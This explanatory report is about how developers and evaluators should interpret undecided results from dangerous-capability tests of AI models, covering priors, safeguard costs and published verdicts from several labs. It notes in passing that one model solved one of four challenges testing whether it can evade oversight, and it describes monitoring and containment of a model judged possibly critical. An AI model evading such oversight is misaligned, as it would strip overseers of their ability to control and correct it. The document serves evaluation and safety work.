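| 70% | under 0.1% | 15% | 85% |

The policy for undecided results will therefore often matter more than the statistics.

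### What to do with an undecided result

METR's protocol puts the burden of proof on the developer, so an undecided result counts as a crossing unless further runs settle it. Otherwise a developer could pass by choosing a test too small to detect a crossing. Under the rules above, a model with a 50% success rate would get a verdict other than "crossed" 62% of the time.

However, treating every undecided model as dangerous would impose safeguards on many models that are not. A model with a 10% success rate would get an undecided verdict 65% of the time. Delay can also reduce safety. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) argues that advanced models should help defenders find vulnerabilities before attackers do, and defenders can't use a model that the developer is holding back.

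A simple calculation shows when each policy makes sense. Let q be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of the safeguards, and H the expected harm that the safeguards would prevent if it has. Safeguards are worth their cost when:

q × H > C

To get q, the evaluator needs a prior. The table uses the uniform and sceptical priors from the discussion of intervals:

| Successes in 10 | q, uniform prior | q, sceptical prior, Beta(1, 9) |
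|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 57% | 13% |
| 6 | 98% | 67% |

Suppose the model succeeds three times, and safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $400 million of expected harm if the model has crossed. Going without them has an expected cost of about $53 million under the sceptical prior and $228 million under the uniform one. Both are above $20 million, so the developer should treat the model as having crossed. If the preventable harm were only $30 million, the expected costs would fall to $4 million and $17 million, both below $20 million, so the developer should wait for positive evidence before paying for safeguards.

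For three successes in ten, even the sceptical evaluator should want safeguards if the harm is more than about 7.5 times their cost, and even the evaluator with the uniform prior should not want them if it is less than about 1.8 times. Between those limits, the decision depends on the prior. For catastrophic risks, the harm is usually many times the cost of a delay, so treating a model with an undecided result as having crossed the threshold seems the right default. That default is probably wrong for a threshold that only covers minor, reversible misuse, such as slightly better spam.

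A developer can also pay for more testing. When safeguards are the default, a perfect test is worth up to (1 − q) × C, the expected saving from dropping safeguards the model doesn't need. In the $400 million example, that is about $17 million under the sceptical prior and $9 million under the uniform one. Real tests are worth less because they make mistakes, but a test with twenty month-long tasks would cost only $2.3 million by the earlier estimate. This supports METR's advice to pause and build better tests before paying for expensive safeguards, provided the developer keeps the model contained in the meantime.

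Developers who don't want to put a price on a catastrophe can set a limit on the risk instead. METR's protocol gives the example of keeping the risk of catastrophe from the next few scale-ups below 0.1%. If q is 13%, a developer can meet that limit without safeguards only if a model that has crossed would cause a catastrophe less than 0.75% of the time, or less than 0.18% if q is 57%. Ten attempts at hacking tasks provide almost no information about how often such a model would cause a catastrophe, so the developer would have to defend that estimate on other grounds.

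### Verdicts in published reports

Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro gives unusually complete numbers. The company sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and lower alert thresholds for early warning. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it past the alert threshold for cyber attacks. Google DeepMind then relied on preliminary results from 13 harder challenges, which simulate complete multi-stage attacks. The model solved none of them, and Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the critical level.

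If those 13 challenges were a random sample of their kind, the model could still solve up to 21% of such challenges with the same number of attempts. The number of attempts also matters. Google DeepMind makes between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. After 10 failures at one challenge, the probability of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, but after 200 failures it could be no higher than 1.5%.

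The critical level is defined by how much the model would help people carry out high-impact attacks, not by a success rate, and experts make the final judgement after reviewing the results. The thirteen failures are decent evidence that the model couldn't run most such attacks alone, but weaker evidence about how much it could help a skilled attacker with single stages. The 11 solved challenges suggest that it could help with some of those stages.

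The same report assesses AI research ability with five tasks from RE-Bench. Google DeepMind ran each task 24 times and calculated intervals by resampling the runs. Those intervals account for variation between runs of these five tasks, but not for the choice of tasks. The score was far below the alert threshold, so wider intervals might not have changed the verdict. The model also solved one of four challenges that test whether it can evade oversight. The exact upper bound for one success in four is 75%, though Google DeepMind calls this part of its assessment exploratory.

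Reports from 2026 vary more in how much they disclose. For cyber attacks, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) concludes that the model "still does not reach the levels of uplift required" for the critical level, according to an excerpt published by ConductAtlas, a governance analysis site. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complains that Google ran its safety tests but gave readers only a quick summary. Without counts, a reader can't tell whether the conclusion is based on three failed tasks or three hundred.

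In August 2026, OpenAI reached a different verdict on Astra, a model it had not yet released. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it announced that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The announcement does not include the number of tasks or attempts.

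OpenAI treated the undecided result much as if the model had reached the level. It tightened security around the model, paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. The missing counts matter less than they would for a pass, because a developer needs less evidence to take precautions than to go without them. Outsiders still can't judge how close the model was to the level.

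Other developers have handled undecided results the same way. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough help with biological weapons to require the company's ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them (*System card*, 2025). Google DeepMind formally labels such cases "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards on that basis.

Two evaluators' 2026 reports relied on even fewer tasks. The AI Security Institute's result for GPT-6.2 Astra came from one range, and METR based its verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly on one task.

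| Report | Hardest tasks | Attempts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind on Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | 13 simulated attacks | 10 to 200 at each | Critical level not reached |
| OpenAI on Astra, 2026 | Not given | Not given | Critical level not ruled out |
| AI Security Institute on GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | 1 cyber range | 12 | Solved in every completed run |

The institute's conclusion is the narrowest of the three and the easiest to check, because it covers only what happened on one range. The two developers' conclusions concern a whole class of dangerous abilities, so they depend much more on judgement.

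An evaluator can also decline to endorse a precise figure, as METR did when it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its 1.1 suite. METR tells readers that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and publishes only estimates it is confident in. A missing result is therefore not evidence that a model is weak.

### What to report

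A reader should be able to recalculate the verdict from the published results, or apply a different threshold. The checklist below includes sample entries for three successes in ten.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Model and set-up | Final release version, with a shell, a web browser and the evaluator's own scaffold |
| Results for each task | One success each on tasks 2, 5 and 9; none on the other seven |
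| Attempts | One at each of ten tasks, from ten different families |
| Success rule and k | Average success rate, k = 1 |
| Budget | 100 million tokens per attempt; two failed runs reached the limit |
| Interval method | Exact one-sided 95% bounds: 9% and 61% |
| Stopping rule | Ten attempts, fixed before the test |
| Exclusions and changed scores | One run restarted after a server crash; no scores changed |
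| Checks | Two people read all ten runs; a person has completed every task |
| Threshold and verdict | 30%, fixed before the test; undecided |
| Exact claim | The test does not settle whether this model, with these tools and this budget, succeeds at least 30% of the time on self-contained network attacks that take a person 64 to 256 hours |
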